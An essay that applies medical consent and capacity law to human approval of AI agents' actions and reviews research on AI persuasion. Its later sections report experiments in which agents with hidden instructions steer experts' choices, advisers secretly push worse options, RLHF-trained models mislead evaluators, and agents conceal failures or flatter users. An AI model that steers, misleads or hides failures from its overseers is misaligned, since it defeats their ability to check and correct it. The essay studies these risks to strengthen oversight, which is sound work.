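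Paternalism is a much weaker objection to testing overseers than to testing patients. A patient who fails a capacity test may lose control over her own body, while an engineer who isn't allowed to approve a deletion loses some discretion over her employer's data that the employer could have withheld anyway. The employer can reasonably require stronger evidence of capacity for approving an agent's request than for refusing it, because a refusal usually causes only some delay. During a cyberattack, however, refusing to let an agent close a security hole might be more dangerous than approving it, and the refusal should then require the stronger evidence.

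Hospital practice would be a poor guide to which of an overseer's answers to check. Berg and colleagues note that most clinicians don't question the capacity of a patient who consents, and some writers recommend using refusal as the signal for an assessment. This makes some sense if the doctor has recommended a treatment in the patient's interest. An employer who did the same with AI agents' requests would assess the engineers who refuse them and not those who approve them, even though the dangerous mistakes are among the approvals.

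Someone also has to estimate the stakes before deciding how much proof to require. In Buchanan and Brock's scheme, the physician does this. If an AI agent rated its own requests, any danger it underestimated would also receive less scrutiny. The employer could avoid this by setting risk categories in advance, such as by treating every deletion from a live database as high-risk.

### An engineer without an impairment

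Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity only if they are unable to decide because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The UK Supreme Court requires a clear causal link between the impairment and the inability. The impairment can be temporary, so an engineer delirious with fever might lack capacity for an evening. Ordinary tiredness at the end of a working day almost certainly doesn't qualify, and neither does a lack of expertise. In law, then, the billing engineer had capacity, and so does a healthy beginner who approves a command she can't understand.

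The impairment requirement protects people's right to make their own decisions. Under the Act, others may make decisions for a person who lacks capacity, in her best interests. Without the requirement, anyone who struggled with a pension form might lose the right to choose a pension. The consequences are less serious for an overseer who can't judge a request, because the request goes to a colleague or waits until the next day. An employer can therefore drop the impairment requirement and ask only the functional question: could this person, at this time and with the help available, understand the request, weigh it and answer it?

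The billing engineer would probably pass even this test. She knows databases, and she could very likely have explained the deletion and its risks if someone had asked her at the sixtieth request. Berg and colleagues distinguish having an ability from using it in a particular case. A patient who can comprehend information may still not comprehend it. The drop in refusals late in a session could reflect a loss of ability or a failure to use it. But the players of Wauters's browser game, who were looking for threats, caught most of the obviously destructive commands, so inattention probably explains many of the failures elsewhere.

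A capacity interview is badly suited to detecting inattention because it makes the person concentrate. Asking the engineer to explain the deletion before she approves it might restore her concentration, which would make the question a useful safeguard. But a good answer the next day would be weak evidence that she had been thinking when she approved it that night. Capacity is necessary for a valid approval but far from sufficient. If she approved only because nobody told her about the backup, the problem was missing information rather than her ability to decide.

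### Requests that nobody can judge

Under the functional test, some requests may be too difficult for any human overseer to decide. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) hold in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer can intervene only if she understands enough to recognise when action is needed and has enough control to take it. They acknowledge that oversight may not be humanly possible in some situations. Agents make such situations more likely because they work quickly and across many systems. Passi and Singh (2026) warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a small mistake can cascade from one workflow to the next.

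In capacity law, the test can't demand more than ordinary human ability. 39 Essex Chambers' commentary *A Local Authority v JB* explains that holding a disabled person to a standard is discriminatory unless everyone should be able to meet it. This limit can't be carried over to approval requests, because it exists to keep people from losing their rights for failing to do what nobody does. It does not protect a customer whose records disappear after an engineer approves a request that no other engineer would have understood either. If no human can tell whether an agent's action is safe, we should conclude that no overseer is able to judge it.

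This group is smaller than it may seem, because an overseer doesn't need to understand how an action works to approve it. Berg and colleagues think that a patient can consent to surgery without understanding much of the technical detail, but she must know, for instance, that general anaesthesia will make her unconscious. Similarly, an engineer can approve a program she couldn't have written if she knows what it is for, what it can reach and what the worst result would be. She can even approve an experiment whose result nobody can predict. Patients join trials of new drugs without knowing whether the drugs work, but they must understand that the outcome is uncertain and roughly how bad it could be.

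If nobody can understand even the worst case, every human would fail the functional test. Suppose an agent proposes to rewrite the software behind a payment network, and nobody can say which payments might fail or for how long. A more senior engineer would be no better able to approve this. Following the Act's principle of giving practicable help first, the company could have the agent split the change into parts that a person can follow, try it on a copy of the system, or limit it to a few accounts so that the possible loss is known. If none of this is feasible, someone might still choose to gamble with a network that only she used. But the engineer would be gambling with other people's money, so her approval would not justify treating the change as authorised, however alert she was.

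## What must the overseer be told, and who should tell them?

The billing engineer knew databases, but she didn't know that the previous night's backup had failed. Whether her approval was valid depends partly on whether anyone had a duty to tell her. Courts have long dealt with a similar problem in medicine, where a patient deciding about surgery usually depends on the surgeon for the facts.

### From medical custom to the patient's choice

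In the early 1970s, most American courts that had considered the question required doctors to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclosed. A federal appeals court in Washington rejected that rule in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). A nineteen-year-old had become paralysed after an operation on his back and a fall in hospital. The surgeon had not mentioned that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. The patient's mother said the surgeon had told her the operation was no more serious than any other. The court ordered a new trial so that a jury could decide whether the surgeon should have disclosed the risk.

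The court doubted that any real custom existed. Doctors who testified about one might be giving their own opinions, and a general habit of silence could pass for a professional standard. More fundamentally, the patient has a right to decide about her treatment, and letting the profession choose what she hears weakens that right. A doctor must therefore disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant. He must also cover the alternatives and the likely result of no treatment, but can leave out dangers that everyone knows about or that the patient has already discovered.

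A company that sells AI agents could likewise argue from custom that its approval requests contain as much information as its competitors' do. Under the reasoning in *Canterbury*, that would be irrelevant, because what the overseer needs to know depends on the decision she is making.

In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test and widened it. Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which gave her a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her doctor did not mention this risk, and explained in court that most diabetic women who heard about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was against their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the baby suffered serious injuries.

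The court held that information is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would likely consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. The second part comes from an Australian case in which the patient was already blind in one eye, so a risk of blindness in the other mattered much more to her.

Whether a risk is material depends on more than its probability. The Scottish courts that first heard the case focused on the very small chance of grave injury to the baby. The UK Supreme Court looked at the obstructed birth itself, an emergency that could also injure the mother, and at how little risk a caesarean carried. Likewise, if an agent tells an overseer that a deletion is 99% likely to succeed, that is of little use unless she knows what she could lose in the other 1%.

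Earlier cases had given some weight to whether the patient asked about risks. The court rejected this because a patient who has never heard of a risk can't ask about it, so relying on questions would leave the least informed patients uninformed. The billing engineer had even less reason to ask, since the agent had told her that a backup existed.

*Montgomery* allows a doctor to withhold information that would seriously harm the patient's health, and to leave out risks that the patient makes clear she doesn't want to hear about. Neither exception fits an overseer. Learning that a backup failed is unlikely to harm the overseer's health, and the risks she might prefer not to hear about are risks to other people's records.

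### Which alternatives to mention

The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) limited the alternatives a doctor has to describe. The patient's family argued that his doctor should have told him about anti-inflammatory drugs. She had not considered them a reasonable treatment because he had no relevant pain and no clear diagnosis of the condition they treat. A responsible body of medical opinion supported her.

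The court held that professional judgment determines which alternatives are reasonable. If ten treatments are possible and a doctor, supported by responsible medical opinion, considers four of them reasonable, she can leave out the other six. But she must describe all four, along with the option of no treatment if that is reasonable. The court reasoned that if doctors had to describe all ten, they would have to explain treatments they thought unsuitable, and patients would struggle to find the useful information in a long list.

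By analogy, an agent can leave out the option of rebuilding the billing system from scratch, but not the option of waiting until morning just because it is ready to proceed. The analogy is weaker for checking the agent's choice of which alternatives to mention. A court can compare a doctor's shortlist with what other responsible doctors think, but AI agents have no such profession. The nearest substitute is the overseer's own profession. A company's database team could decide in advance that every request to delete live data must mention three alternatives: making a new backup, trying the change on a copy, and waiting.

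### Disclosure and understanding

A doctor can disclose everything and still leave the patient confused. Under *Canterbury v Spence*, a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has done his duty, even if the patient, through no fault of the doctor's, doesn't fully grasp it. *Montgomery* requires the information to be comprehensible, and the judges warned that giving the patient too much technical detail or routinely getting a signature on a form is not enough. Both rulings concern the doctor's duty. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether a patient who understood very little has validly consented.

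For Faden and Beauchamp, autonomous authorisation requires the patient to understand what she would consider relevant to her decision. Disclosure then matters mainly because it helps her understand. But many people who sign consent forms don't understand them. Joffe and colleagues (2001) surveyed American cancer patients who had joined clinical trials. They found that 29% wrongly agreed that the treatment under study had already been proven best for their type of cancer, and another 40% were unsure. Nearly two thirds didn't recognise that taking part carried risks beyond those of standard treatment.

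Asking people to repeat the information back seems to help a little. Fink and colleagues (2010), in *Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back*, ran a randomised trial in American veterans' hospitals. Patients who had to repeat back key facts before surgery scored about 71% on a comprehension test, compared with about 68% for the others. In another study, an expert panel agreed on the facts people must understand to give valid consent to a biobank, which stores tissue samples for research. Beskow and Weinfurt (2019) found that a third of potential participants still missed some of these facts after reviewing them and retaking a test. When the experts saw the results, many were unwilling to exclude those participants.

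In *Informed Consent: What Must Be Disclosed and What Must Be Understood?*, Millum and Bromwich (2021) think the panel's reluctance may be justified. Suppose a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has risks A and B and may have others that nobody knows about. The volunteer's consent seems valid if the researcher is unaware of a further risk, C, but invalid if she knows about C and doesn't tell him. He understands the same facts in both cases, so his understanding can't explain the difference.

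Their explanation is that the researcher who hides C illegitimately controls the volunteer's decision. To avoid this, she must disclose anything she knows if she has reason to think it relevant to his decision and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. A researcher who keeps quiet to spare him worry also controls what he can consider, so her good intentions don't excuse her. By contrast, the volunteer needs to understand only that he is being asked for consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. He doesn't need to understand the risks, just as someone can lend a car for an hour without knowing why the borrower wants it.

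The example with risk C shows that withholding a fact can invalidate consent even if the person understands everything else. It does not show that understanding the risks is unnecessary, and Bioethics Today's *The Idea of a “Standard View” of Informed Consent* still defends autonomous authorisation as the basic meaning of informed consent. Miller and Wertheimer's *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, however, objects that requiring substantial understanding can work against people's interests by keeping them out of trials they would prefer to join.

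Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics* (2007), focus on the communication between the two parties. They see consent as a way for one person to waive particular rights or obligations of another, which works only if the exchange is intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest. No consent can be fully specific, and more detail doesn't always make it better. O'Neill's *Some limits of informed consent* (2003) concludes that consent procedures exist to limit deception and coercion, so they should let people control how much information they receive and withdraw consent they have given. An approval request could do this by opening with a short summary, offering details on demand, and including a way to stop the action. However, withdrawing consent does little good after the agent has done something irreversible, such as deleting a column.

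An overseer should have to understand more than Millum and Bromwich require of a volunteer. Their low threshold is attractive because it lets people take risks with their own bodies without first having to prove that they understand them. The engineer is taking risks with customers' records, and her employer requires her approval so that somebody checks the action. She can't check it if she doesn't understand what could go wrong, even if the agent has been perfectly candid. A valid approval therefore needs adequate disclosure and an understanding of the main consequences. A company can check disclosure by keeping a copy of what appeared on the screen, but it needs other evidence of understanding.

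### Did the agent know, and would it have mattered?

On Millum and Bromwich's account, much depends on whether the billing agent knew that the backup had failed. If it read the backup report and left out the failure, it resembles the researcher who hides risk C. If it never read the report, it resembles a negligent researcher who hasn't learned of a well-known risk. They fault the negligent researcher for her ignorance but don't consider it illegitimate control, because she is in no better position than the volunteer to know about the risk.

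An employer can check whether the agent had opened the backup report without settling whether a language model knows anything. For the customers, it hardly matters whether the agent had opened it. If an agent reports a backup without checking that it worked, its assurance to the engineer is baseless, and her employer should count that as a defect in the approval too.

A missing fact undermines an approval only if it could have changed the decision. After an accident, almost anyone would say the fact would have changed their decision. *Canterbury v Spence* deals with this hindsight by basing the test on what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with adequate information. The same test suits an overseer. A competent engineer who knew about the failed backup would almost certainly have waited.

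The law of negligence is a poor model in one respect, though, because a patient can sue only if the undisclosed risk materialises and harms her. Under that rule, the engineer would have had no complaint if the deletion had gone smoothly, even though she approved it without knowing a fact that would probably have made her refuse.

### What a request should state

These arguments imply that a request for a serious action should contain at least six things. The table gives an example of each for the billing database, with some details invented.

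| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Known obstacles | Last night's backup failed. |
| Exact action | Permanently delete the column of tax references from the live billing database. |
| Who is affected | Every customer loses one entry from their record. |
| Reversibility | The latest working backup is two days old, so newer entries could not be recovered. |
| Alternatives | Make a new backup first, try the deletion on a copy, or wait until morning at little cost. |
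| Uncertainty | The agent found no use of the column in the main program, but did not check the monthly reports. |

The overseer must be told the exact action because if she doesn't know what she is permitting, she hasn't permitted it. In Millum and Bromwich's example, a man who agrees to let a woman kiss him has not agreed to let her cut his hair. Who is affected and how reversible the action is help determine how serious a mistake would be, and so whether even a small chance of one is material. The requirement to disclose alternatives follows from *McCulloch*. A statement of uncertainty serves the same purpose for the overseer as the warning about unknown risks does for the volunteer, but it is more useful if the agent specifies what it checked and what it only assumed.

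Requests should state known obstacles first, because these are the facts most likely to make an overseer refuse. Montgomery's doctor withheld the risk for that reason. But Hossain and colleagues found that fuller prompts take longer to read, and an overseer who received sixty a day would soon lose patience. Companies should reserve full prompts for actions that could do serious damage. For a routine test run, the exact command may be enough.

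### When the agent describes its own action

Unlike a patient, who relies on her doctor's expertise, an overseer is expected to catch the agent's mistakes. Yet she usually has to judge the agent's proposed actions by a description the agent wrote. This is a problem even if the agent never tries to deceive anyone. If an agent wrongly believes a column is unused, the same error will lead it to propose deleting the column and to describe the deletion as safe.

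*The informed oversight problem* (2016), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, analyses a related difficulty in training, where an overseer scores an agent's actions and the agent learns to do whatever scores well. Even an overseer who is more capable than the agent can misjudge its work, because the agent can have information about how it produced the work that the work itself doesn't reveal. Suppose she asks for an original story and the agent copies one from an obscure book. Copying is easy, but to detect it she might have to search everything the agent has read. If she sees only the story, she gives it a high score, which rewards the agent for plagiarism.

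To score the story correctly, the overseer needs to know what the agent knows about where the story came from. She could try to inspect the agent's internal workings or require it to submit an explanation with the story. But the agent also writes the explanation, and if she can't check it, training will reward explanations that merely convince her. Even an overseer who is more intelligent than the agent can lack the information she needs. The billing engineer may understand databases far better than the agent does and still not know what was in a backup report she never saw.

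Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents misrepresented their tools' results or wrote reports that concealed failures. They also cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Relying on the plan saves time, but it fails when the agent's actions differ from the plan, which is when the overseer most needs to notice.

Even if a developer instructs the agent to report every obstacle it meets, an overseer reading a request that mentions none can't tell whether there were none or the agent left them out. An agent's reports might also become less complete while it takes fewer improper actions, so a developer has to test its actions and the completeness of its reports separately.

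### Information from elsewhere

Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop is a meaningful safeguard only if she can independently see what is happening in it. The simplest way to let her do so is to show her a direct record of the proposed change. Database software can display the exact command and count the records it would alter, and programmers routinely review a diff, a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit. Such a record doesn't depend on the agent's account, provided the agent can't edit it. The record can be simple, since even a plain log helped participants in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

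But a record of the change doesn't show its consequences. The command to delete a column looks the same whether or not last night's backup worked. The company's software could fetch the backup's status directly and display it beside every deletion request, which would probably have stopped the engineer. This works only for facts that somebody thought to include. Rehearsing the change on a copy of the database can reveal consequences that nobody predicted, but not those that arise from differences between the copy and the live system.

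A more flexible option is to have a second language model summarise the action in plain words. This summariser could explain what a long script does when a diff may not make that clear. But if it reads the agent's explanation, it may repeat the agent's mistake, and if it is built on the same model, it may miss the same problems. Hidden instructions that mislead the agent could also mislead the summariser. The developer can reduce these risks by giving it only the user's instructions, the command, and records that the agent can't alter, although it will then have less information about why the agent chose the action. The summariser can also accidentally leave out something important, so the overseer still needs access to the original record.

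*Is Consent-GPT valid?* (2025) offers some evidence from medicine on how people regard an AI system that explains somebody else's action. In the study, 376 people in Britain read the same conversation about gallbladder surgery, presented as the patient talking to an AI system, a junior doctor or the surgeon. Participants generally considered consent through the AI system valid, but rated it lower than consent through a human. When the patient suffered a complication that nobody had mentioned, support for suing the hospital rose markedly, whoever had conducted the conversation. In every version, the surgeon reviewed the consent documents before operating. An overseer needs a similar separation between the agent that acts and the source that explains, but she may have nobody like the surgeon to check the explanation.

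Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* suggests the more radical change of having competent intermediaries evaluate risks on people's behalf. It argues that online privacy notices fail because people can't read them all, understand them, evaluate the risks or refuse the terms, and that patients face similar obstacles when hospitals tell them about AI tools. A company could apply the same idea by sending deletion requests to a database specialist instead of whoever is running the agent. That would help if that person couldn't interpret the facts. But if the request omitted those facts, the specialist would be just as badly informed unless she had her own access to the systems involved.

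Who informs the overseer should therefore depend on where the information is. The company's software should supply facts that it can look up reliably, such as the state of the backup. The agent should report what only it has encountered, including failed attempts and unchecked assumptions. Before approving an irreversible action, the overseer should also check the most important fact herself. The engineer could have done so here, but her failure was the most excusable, because she had read in the request that there was a backup.

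## How far can a language model move the person who decides?

An overseer who has every relevant fact may still decide as the AI agent suggests. In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial that gives strong reason to doubt that experts keep the decisions that matter when they work with an AI agent. The company's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent runs the numbers and gives advice while the expert makes those decisions.

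### The coin-flip trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had) to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the members had signed up for an advisory service. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or discontinue it. Its threshold was a rise in productivity of about 3 to 4%, but it had not said how to measure productivity.

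Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour and made four analytical decisions before recommending what the board should do. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, all of them reasonable. Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), which also gives the results for each decision.

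| Decision | Options | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Count every farm equally, or weight farms by production | 90% |
| Method | Compare changes over time, or compare levels with statistical adjustments | 82% |
| Scope | Enrolled farms only, or the full membership | 81% |

For each decision by each analyst, including the final recommendation, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat this preference as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that decision, and make the best case the data allowed. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way.

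The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the four analytical decisions. Had they ignored it, they would have matched it about half of the time. To see how much the agent changed, let *a* be the share of analysts who choose the first option when the agent favours it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent favours the second. The effect of the agent's preference is *a* − *b*. Since the coin produces each preference half of the time:

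share who follow the agent = ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*)

A share of 86% therefore means an effect of 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83). If nobody opposed the agent just to be contrary, the coin determined about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analyst would have picked the same option whichever one the agent favoured.

In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent did. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. The sample is small, but chance is very unlikely to explain so large a gap. One analyst had spent more than forty minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. When the agent argued against two of the plan's choices, the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

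The agent's advice about the final recommendation seemed to matter much less. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured discontinuing it. Herdağdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). This could be due to chance, but a trial with about 25 people on each side would often fail to detect a real effect of that size. They also estimated that the agent made analysts 23 points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result was even less certain (p = 0.110).

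By that stage the estimate either reached the board's threshold or did not, which left little to argue about, but the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that those four coin flips alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

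The same thing could happen to the billing engineer. Suppose she had asked the agent in the morning how to stop showing tax references to support staff, and it had argued for deleting the column instead of hiding it. By evening, the only question in the approval request would be whether to run the deletion. Nobody would have pressed her to say yes, yet her answer would depend on a choice the agent had largely made for her.

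### How the analysts explained their choices

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option over the other, without being able to reread their conversations with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Fifty-two percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

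The analysts' confidence also did not indicate whether they had followed the agent. 凤凰网 reports that analysts who followed it on all four decisions averaged 71, and those who departed from it at least once averaged 73, on a scale where 0 meant a coin toss and 100 meant staking their professional reputation. None of them suspected that someone had chosen the agent's preferences in advance.

A person who repeats an argument may still have understood and accepted it. The questionnaire asked for reasons, and someone who learns a good argument from a colleague can hold it sincerely without naming the colleague. But this repetition limits what an employer can learn from a written justification. The billing engineer's ability to state what the deletion removes is good evidence that she understood it, but her reasons for preferring deletion to hiding the column may have come from the agent without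 her knowing it.

People misjudge other influences in the same way. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with altered prices. The altered prices shifted the agents' valuations as strongly as the students'. The students admitted that the listed price influenced them, while the agents mostly insisted that they relied on the property's features and their own judgment.

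### What the trial can't show

Both options were defensible at every step, so following the agent was not a mistake. An analyst with no strong reason to prefer yield per hectare loses little by accepting a reasoned suggestion to use yield per unit of cost. The trial measured deference, not how often people accept something wrong, so its 86% can't be compared with the catch rates from experiments with dangerous commands.

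The study also had no human adviser for comparison, and a confident colleague with an hour to make the case might have moved the analysts nearly as far. As Herdağdelen and colleagues acknowledge, it can't distinguish analysts whom the agent persuaded from those who went along to get the work done. There are signs of both. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of decisions, which looks like going along. The signs of persuasion are that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, presumably often before the analyst had formed one, and seldom explained why a competent person might choose the other option.

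Cornelißen reports several other weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. An effect of 72 points would survive most changes to the plan, but the late registration is a reason for more caution about the borderline results. The study used only one task, with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. An engineer who has run the same database for years should be harder to move on questions about that database.

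Finally, the agent was instructed to argue for a side, which an ordinary agent is not. But an ordinary agent may still have preferences. When the researchers ran the agent without assigning it a preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The trial doesn't show how hard an agent would argue for those options without being told to. If it does argue for them, two engineers who each consult the same model before approving a change are checking it less independently than they appear to be.

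Expertise gave no clear protection. According to another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), none of experience, education, self-rated skill or trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence. The trial had only 50 people, so it could have detected only large differences. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, describe a more hopeful result from 20 professionals who completed a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often accepted slower progress to break the task down and check the output. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people notice when something is wrong, and nothing was wrong in the coin-flip trial.

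An employer who banned agents to protect her analysts' independence might well get worse analyses. Eleven further analysts chose not to use AI, and reviewers who did not know which group had done each analysis found severe flaws in 6 of their 11 analyses, compared with 3 of the 50 made with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The comparison was not randomised, and people who turn down an agent may differ from those who accept one. With only 11 analysts in the group without AI, its true rate of severe flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

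### What makes a model persuasive

Much larger experiments on political opinions help explain how a model changes people's minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of about nine minutes.

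Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. More psychological strategies worked less well than facts and evidence, and two of them, moral reframing and a technique from doorstep campaigning called deep canvassing, did worse than the basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual added 0.4 points on average. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month later.

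The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims, and accuracy fell when they did this. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt moved opinions by about 16 points, and almost 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

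However, the false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The errors look like a by-product of saying so much. An overseer should therefore not be reassured by a long list of reasons in an approval request, because the length may persuade her whether or not the reasons are true.

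The follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, against much tougher human competition. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues, were paid to research them in advance, and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did, and 8.2 points further than ordinary paid volunteers did. Eight hours of coaching did not make the debaters significantly more persuasive, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

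The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage and did only as well as the debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come from how much it can say in the time available, not from any special power to persuade.

Some of an overseer's questions have correct answers, unlike most questions about policy. The main experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers while a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, argued for the right or the wrong one. It also paid the human persuaders if they succeeded.

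| Persuader | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Honest persuasion from Claude raised accuracy by 12 percentage points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15. People had little ability to tell whether Claude was deceiving them on a given question.

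Quiz takers still rejected the wrong answer more often than not, even when Claude argued for it. Claude's lead over human persuaders began at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with each question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers, and people who had confidently rejected one of its false arguments followed it less afterwards. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the human persuaders from the first, but it was better than they were at deceiving people.

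### Models that learn to mislead

In all of these experiments, someone told the model what to argue for, but training can also produce a misleading model without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge short computer programs and answers to reading questions. The training did not make the models better at either task, but evaluators accepted incorrect answers more often, by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

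This is a practical example of the difficulty Christiano described in 2016. It also gives some support to the warning by Mitchell and colleagues that an agent trained on approvals may learn to write requests that tired people accept. That support is indirect because Wen's models are now far out of date and were not asking permission to act.

Later work has found a similar trade-off on a larger scale. Hackenburg and colleagues built a program that predicted which of a dozen replies would persuade a participant most. Using its choices made open models 2.3 points more persuasive but reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. This shows that choosing replies for their effect on people can lower accuracy even when nobody rewards false statements, though the loss was small and a developer would not select so openly for persuasion in an ordinary coding agent.

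A model with a hidden aim can also move people towards a choice that is plainly worse for them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) summarises an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues. In it, 233 people considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Each decision had one best option. Some advisers were neutral, while others had a secret instruction to promote a worse option. The secret instruction raised the odds that someone would prefer the worse option roughly five- to eightfold, a shift of up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones.

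Most people still thought these advisers were helpful. In the financial decisions, 87% said the adviser with the hidden aim was helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Also giving the adviser established manipulation tactics made no reliable difference, and some participants noticed unprompted that it might have an ulterior motive. The decisions were hypothetical, and the advisers had at least ten turns of conversation and a profile of each person's personality, far more than an approval request offers. Still, an engineer's satisfaction with her agent is weak evidence that its advice is sound.

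### Sycophancy

A model can also influence people through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. If the billing engineer had asked, "The backup ran last night, didn't it?", a sycophantic agent might have said yes without checking. That would have made her more confident without giving her any evidence that the backup ran.

The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to test five models. The models often agreed with users more readily when they had information about them, and for three of the five, a condensed profile of the user increased agreement the most. One model showed no significant change, so giving a model a memory does not always have this effect. In other studies the article describes, sycophantic advice about personal conflicts made people like the assistant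 more, but it also made them less willing to take responsibility or make amends.

Analysts usually gave in when the coin-flip agent contradicted them, whereas a sycophantic agent gives in to the user. In both cases the person and the agent end up agreeing, so their agreement is poor evidence that either of them checked anything.

Anthropic looked for more extreme effects in about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A model rated each conversation's potential to disempower the user by making her beliefs less accurate, giving her value judgments that were not really hers, or leading her to act against her values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for distorted value judgments in about 1 in 2,100, and for distorted actions in about 1 in 6,000. Milder cases appeared in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. The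 most common mechanism for distorted beliefs was sycophantic validation, in which Claude confirmed speculative theories with replies such as "EXACTLY".

The users were rarely passive. They asked Claude what to do or had it write messages for them, and usually accepted its answers with little resistance. Users who rated their conversations gave more favourable ratings than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings were below average when there were signs that users had acted on distorted values or sent a message that did not reflect what they wanted. Some of these users wrote that they should have listened to their intuition. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. Users who leave ratings may be unusual, and Anthropic could mostly see only the potential for harm, not whether harm followed.

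The study has limited bearing on agents at work. Anthropic filtered out purely technical conversations before the rating, on the grounds that disempowerment hardly arises in them, and the rate for software development was close to zero. The highest rates were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. The timing of the regret is the most relevant finding for overseers, because people judged the influence most favourably before they had seen its consequences, which is also when an overseer has to approve a request.

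### From opinions to approvals

Most persuasion experiments measure how far someone's opinion moves along a scale, but an overseer has to say yes or no. A shift of ten points on a hundred-point scale changes her answer only if she was already close to changing it. It would hardly help an agent get approval for a command she recognises as destructive, but it might decide a case where she was torn between approving and waiting.

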